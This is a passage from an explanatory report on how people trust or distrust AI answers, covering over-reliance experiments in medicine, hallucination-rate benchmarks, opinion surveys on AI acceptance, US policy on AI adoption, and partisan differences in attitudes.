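One objection is that researchers plant errors more often than users encounter them. In the physicians' trial, one group received wrong advice on half of its cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice.

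The objection is right about total harm. If wrong advice lowers physicians' performance by about 28 points on each affected case, the average loss is 14 points when half the advice is wrong but only 1.4 points when 5% is wrong. The objection has much less bearing, however, on how likely people are to accept any particular wrong answer. They may even be more likely to accept one when errors are rare. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, and Jones and colleagues' experiment also supports this possibility.

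Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, because researchers tend to choose errors that matter and that a careful person could catch, while a model's own errors may be subtler or more absurd. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* avoids this problem by giving physicians unaltered model output based on real hospital admission records. When the output was what the researchers called biased, the physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse. The physicians also tended to rate this output less favourably, so they had apparently noticed that something was wrong. The study is only weak evidence of over-reliance, because the odds ratio of 46 had a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800, and an unchanged answer may mean only that the advice did not help.

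In some uses, natural errors are also about as common as the planted ones. According to Voronoi, AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases the European Broadcasting Union tested in 2025.

### What users say about their own reliance

Many users think they rely on AI too much. In the Elon survey, 39% of LLM users said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% at least sometimes felt that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts. Yet 42% said that using AI had improved their critical thinking, compared with 8% who said it had made it worse.

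Rainie and Anderson also found that 66% of users cross-checked answers against other sources and 51% had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly. By their own account, these users are far from blindly trusting, but the survey did not measure how often they check, and they may overstate a habit that sounds responsible. The 39% figure is not a rate of over-reliance either, because someone can depend heavily on a model that is usually right, and someone who has accepted a false answer without noticing has no reason to report it.

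### How often models guess in late 2026

Models still state falsehoods in late 2026, but they differ widely in how often they guess when they lack the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that most tests encourage guessing, because they reward right answers and do not penalise wrong ones. Its own test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), deducts points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. Models must answer without looking anything up, and the firm selected questions that are hard for leading models.

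The firm Artificial Analysis bases its "hallucination rate" on the questions that a model did not answer correctly. The rate is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. In the autumn of 2026, it ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If a model answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, it would give a false answer to about 12 of the other 20 at a rate of 59%, and to about one at a rate of 4%.

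A model with a higher rate can still give fewer false answers if it knows more. Out of 100 questions, a model that gets 90 right and has a rate of 59% gives about six false answers among the other 10, while one that gets 30 right and has a rate of 10% gives seven among the other 70. The questions are hard and the models cannot search the web, so these figures don't measure how often an ordinary user will get a false answer.

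Hallucination rates were generally higher a year earlier. The Decoder reported 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 81% for GPT-5.1 and 64% for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The firm that runs the test has since revised it, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Google's fall from 88% to 4% is hard to dismiss. In MIT Sloan Management Review's column, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested that a model that could correctly predict its own accuracy would offer another way to solve the hallucination problem. A low hallucination rate is a step in that direction, because users get a warning in most cases where they would otherwise have to catch the error themselves.

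## Why concern about distrust and political division returned

While researchers were documenting the false answers that users accept, public attitudes towards AI worsened. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and 1,488 in mid-2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The surveys asked how acceptable it was to use AI in seven decision-making scenarios and how much control humans should keep. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and support for leaving decisions to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%.

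The fall in acceptance was statistically clear in four of the seven scenarios. The two surveys cannot show whether ChatGPT caused it, because they were 17 months apart and other things changed in between, including a surge in Swiss press coverage of AI. The researchers defined AI for respondents as software that learns from data and makes decisions or predictions, and gave voice assistants and self-driving cars as examples, so respondents were not rating chatbots. Baumann and colleagues also distinguish acceptance from trust, since a person can believe that a system is accurate and still object to its use in a particular decision.

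Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 52% in June 2026. Nearly all of that rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the figure went from 38% to 52%. The overall figure has barely moved since, but between 2023 and 2026 concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

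Americans used AI more over the same period. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The comparison is approximate because in 2024 Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had ever used one. Elon University's May 2026 survey found even higher use, so the level is uncertain, but both surveys found an increase.

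The same thing happened in other countries. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, which the researchers defined as relying on its output or sharing information with it. In 17 of the countries, they could compare the answers with a survey from late 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Willingness to rely on AI had fallen from 52% to 43%, and the share of people worried about it had risen from 49% to 62%, while the share of employees using AI at work had risen from 54% to 67%.

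Two in three of those employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. A country can therefore have many wary citizens and many careless users, and some people are probably both.

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust fell because people had used the tools and learned their limits, including hallucinations. If so, some of the decline was a correction of over-trust. The survey cannot show whether this happened, because it did not compare people's confidence with how well the systems performed.

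### Why rejection costs more as systems improve

Improvements in AI explain the subject's return in 2025 better than a new wave of distrust does, because public concern about AI had levelled off by 2023. As the loss formula implies, someone who keeps rejecting the same share of right answers loses more when more of the answers are right.

The debate now extends to higher-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis. In 2024 Goh and colleagues published *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial in which 50 US physicians worked through written cases. All could use their usual resources, and half could also consult GPT-4. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored about 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

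The physicians may have seen good advice and ignored it, which would be under-reliance. But the researchers had prompted the model carefully, and physicians who asked vaguer questions may never have received its best answers.

GPT-4 is now old, and the gap between AI and physicians has grown. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science*, also described in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

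These scores limit how many correct diagnoses a physician could miss by rejecting the system's answers. Suppose that a physician and the system each diagnose the same 100 very hard cases at those rates. By always ignoring the system, the physician would miss between 47 and 64 diagnoses that it got right. Always deferring to it would lose at most 17 that the physician got right.

Microsoft's study compared performance and did not measure trust, so it doesn't show how often physicians would take the system's advice. Checking that advice is still useful despite the system's large average advantage, because the system makes errors, and the physicians in Pakistan who received wrong advice from GPT-4o did noticeably worse.

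*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI being used for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. But people were generally open to AI doing medical and administrative work if a human reviewed it. Whether review helps depends on the reviewer. At the accuracy rates in Microsoft's hard cases, a physician who replaced the system's diagnosis with their own would usually make things worse, though spotting an error in someone else's diagnosis may be easier than making the right one unaided.

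### Distrust as an obstacle for governments

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The administration argued that the main bottleneck was now "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large, established organisations, rather than the supply of models and tools. It listed "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology" among the reasons sectors such as healthcare were slow to adopt AI. It wanted American industry to develop a "try-first" culture.

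In 2020, the European Commission had also blamed distrust for slow uptake, but had proposed regulation as the solution. The Trump administration blamed both distrust and complex regulation, and proposed removing rules that it thought held AI back. It also proposed setting national standards in fields such as healthcare and measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks. Without such measurements, an official cannot tell whether a hospital that turns down an AI tool is prejudiced or has correctly judged that the tool does not work. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration acknowledged that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which gives hospitals some reason to be cautious.

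The plan also brought distrust of AI on political grounds into federal policy. It recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework, for which NIST had written its guidance on over-reliance a year earlier.

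In 2024, the legal scholars Sunstein and Gaffe had raised a related worry that courts and agencies could meet serious public resistance if they relied on algorithms, even where the algorithms were better. Their examples include tax audits, security screening and bail. In research they cite, an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges on bail decisions. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but it may be impossible to identify those judges in time to decide who should follow its advice.

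Sunstein and Gaffe accept that people sometimes have good reason to reject an algorithm. They describe a study of corporate IT staff who overrode one because they foresaw harm to other parts of the company's systems. Sunstein and Gaffe hope that understanding algorithm aversion will help institutions overcome it, but caution that the considerations may differ for large language models.

They cite emerging evidence that people use algorithms more consistently when making actual judgments than when answering hypothetical questions, an open question that affects how to read the polls. Someone who tells a pollster that a human should screen travellers might still use the accurate algorithm if they were the official in charge. The pooled experiments give this idea only weak support, since aversion was about the same with or without real incentives. Those experiments also showed less aversion in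 recent years, while polls showed more concern. Both trends are possible because the experiments compared an AI with a human on a task, while the polls measured views on AI's place in society.

### What Republicans and Democrats disagree about

In American polls, Republicans and Democrats now nearly agree on how concerned they are about AI, but they differ widely on other questions. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that this difference had gone by June 2025. Republican concern fell by nine points from 2023, while Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025.

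The gaps appear when pollsters ask about regulators, companies and the seriousness of the risks. The last row of the table is from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and the other rows are from Pew.

| What respondents said | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | June 2025 | 50% | 51% |
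| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | March 2025 | 54% | 36% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |
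| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 29% | 53% |

Democrats and Republicans switched positions on government regulation of AI between 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and 2026, under Donald Trump. Both sides had access to the same AI models, so the switch probably had more to do with who was in office than with anyone's experience of AI. In another sign of this, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted their own country to do so. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU.

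The partisan gap in confidence in companies is harder to explain by a change of president alone. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to lack confidence in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were 12 points more likely to. Politics may still explain the gap if people associate AI companies with the administration, but pollsters did not ask respondents for their reasons.

The 24-point gap in September 2026 does not prove that general concern has split along party lines since June 2025. YouGov asked how serious the risks are, while Pew asked whether people feel more concerned than excited. YouGov also reported independents separately, at 45%, whereas Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it. Leaving these leaners out can make the parties look further apart.

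All of these questions concern attitudes to AI or to the institutions around it, which may not match how people treat its answers. A Democrat who distrusts the regulator, for example, may still follow a chatbot's tax advice. To find out whether Democrats reject more right answers than Republicans do, or whether Republicans accept more wrong ones, a researcher would have to give members of both parties the same answers, with known accuracy, and compare their error rates.

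### Distrust of institutions and under-trust of answers

The main objection to treating these polls as evidence of under-trust is that most of the distrust they record has little to do with the quality of AI's answers. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. For example, people strongly distrust autonomous weapons largely because they think these weapons are less moral than human soldiers, a concern that greater accuracy would not address.

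The surveys support the objection. Gillespie and colleagues found that 65% of people believed AI systems could provide accurate and reliable output, but only 52% thought them safe and ethically sound. The American figures are similar. In February 2026, 28% of US adults told Pew that chatbots made them better informed, and 5% said less informed. Only 49% used chatbots, so more than half of users thought they were better informed. Yet 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% a positive one.

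One reason is concern about jobs. McClain and Park report that 71% of adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. An office worker who uses a chatbot every day may fear for her job because its answers are good, so her fear doesn't mean she trusts those answers too little.

Some of the distrust may also be warranted. About 43% of people in the KPMG and Melbourne survey said they had experienced or seen harm from AI, such as inaccurate results, loss of privacy or less contact with other people. These reports are unverified, but they are at least a reason for caution.

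Even so, distrust of companies or regulators can keep people away from tools that would help them. In a statistical model of their survey data, Gillespie and colleagues found that trust in AI depended most on whether people thought the laws were adequate and had confidence in the organisations using it. People who trusted AI also used it more, with a correlation of 0.48. That doesn't prove that trust leads to use, because people may come to trust AI after finding it helpful.

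Their results for employees make the case for raising trust look weaker. Among people whose employers used AI, trust had almost no relationship with how often they used it after the researchers controlled for other factors. The coefficient was 0.05, compared with 0.46 for AI literacy, meaning training, knowledge and skill with AI. Employees who trusted AI more were also less likely to examine its output critically (−0.24), while those with more AI literacy were more likely to do so (0.41). A single survey cannot establish that these relationships are causal. If they are, a campaign to make employees trust AI would increase use only slightly and reduce checking, while teaching them about AI would increase both.

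Training is not a complete answer, however. Employees with AI training were more likely than others to engage critically with AI most of the time (53% versus 40%), but also more likely to report careless or inappropriate use (63% versus 46%), even after the researchers accounted for how often they used it.

Distrust probably does more harm through institutions than through individual choices. Someone who distrusts an AI company can still try its chatbot in a few minutes, but a patient cannot use a diagnostic system that a hospital rejected for fear of a public backlash, and may never learn that the hospital considered one.

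Everett and colleagues accept that people will get the benefits of AI only if they trust it, but argue that more trust is not a goal in itself. They cite experiments in which over-trust led people to take financial risks or to misjudge whether someone was an enemy combatant or a civilian. They think it matters more whether a system deserves trust than whether people trust it. A company can raise trust in a product by labelling it "trustworthy AI" without improving it, much as a company can exaggerate how green it is. Researchers who discover what makes people trust AI can unintentionally help companies do this, because the same features raise trust in bad systems as well as good ones.

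Everett and colleagues also doubt that calibrated trust settles whether people should use AI. They point out that even if an AI could teach students and grade their work as well as human teachers do, and everyone knew it, it would not follow that schools should replace their teachers. Parents who objected might have judged the AI's ability correctly and still want their children to learn from a person.
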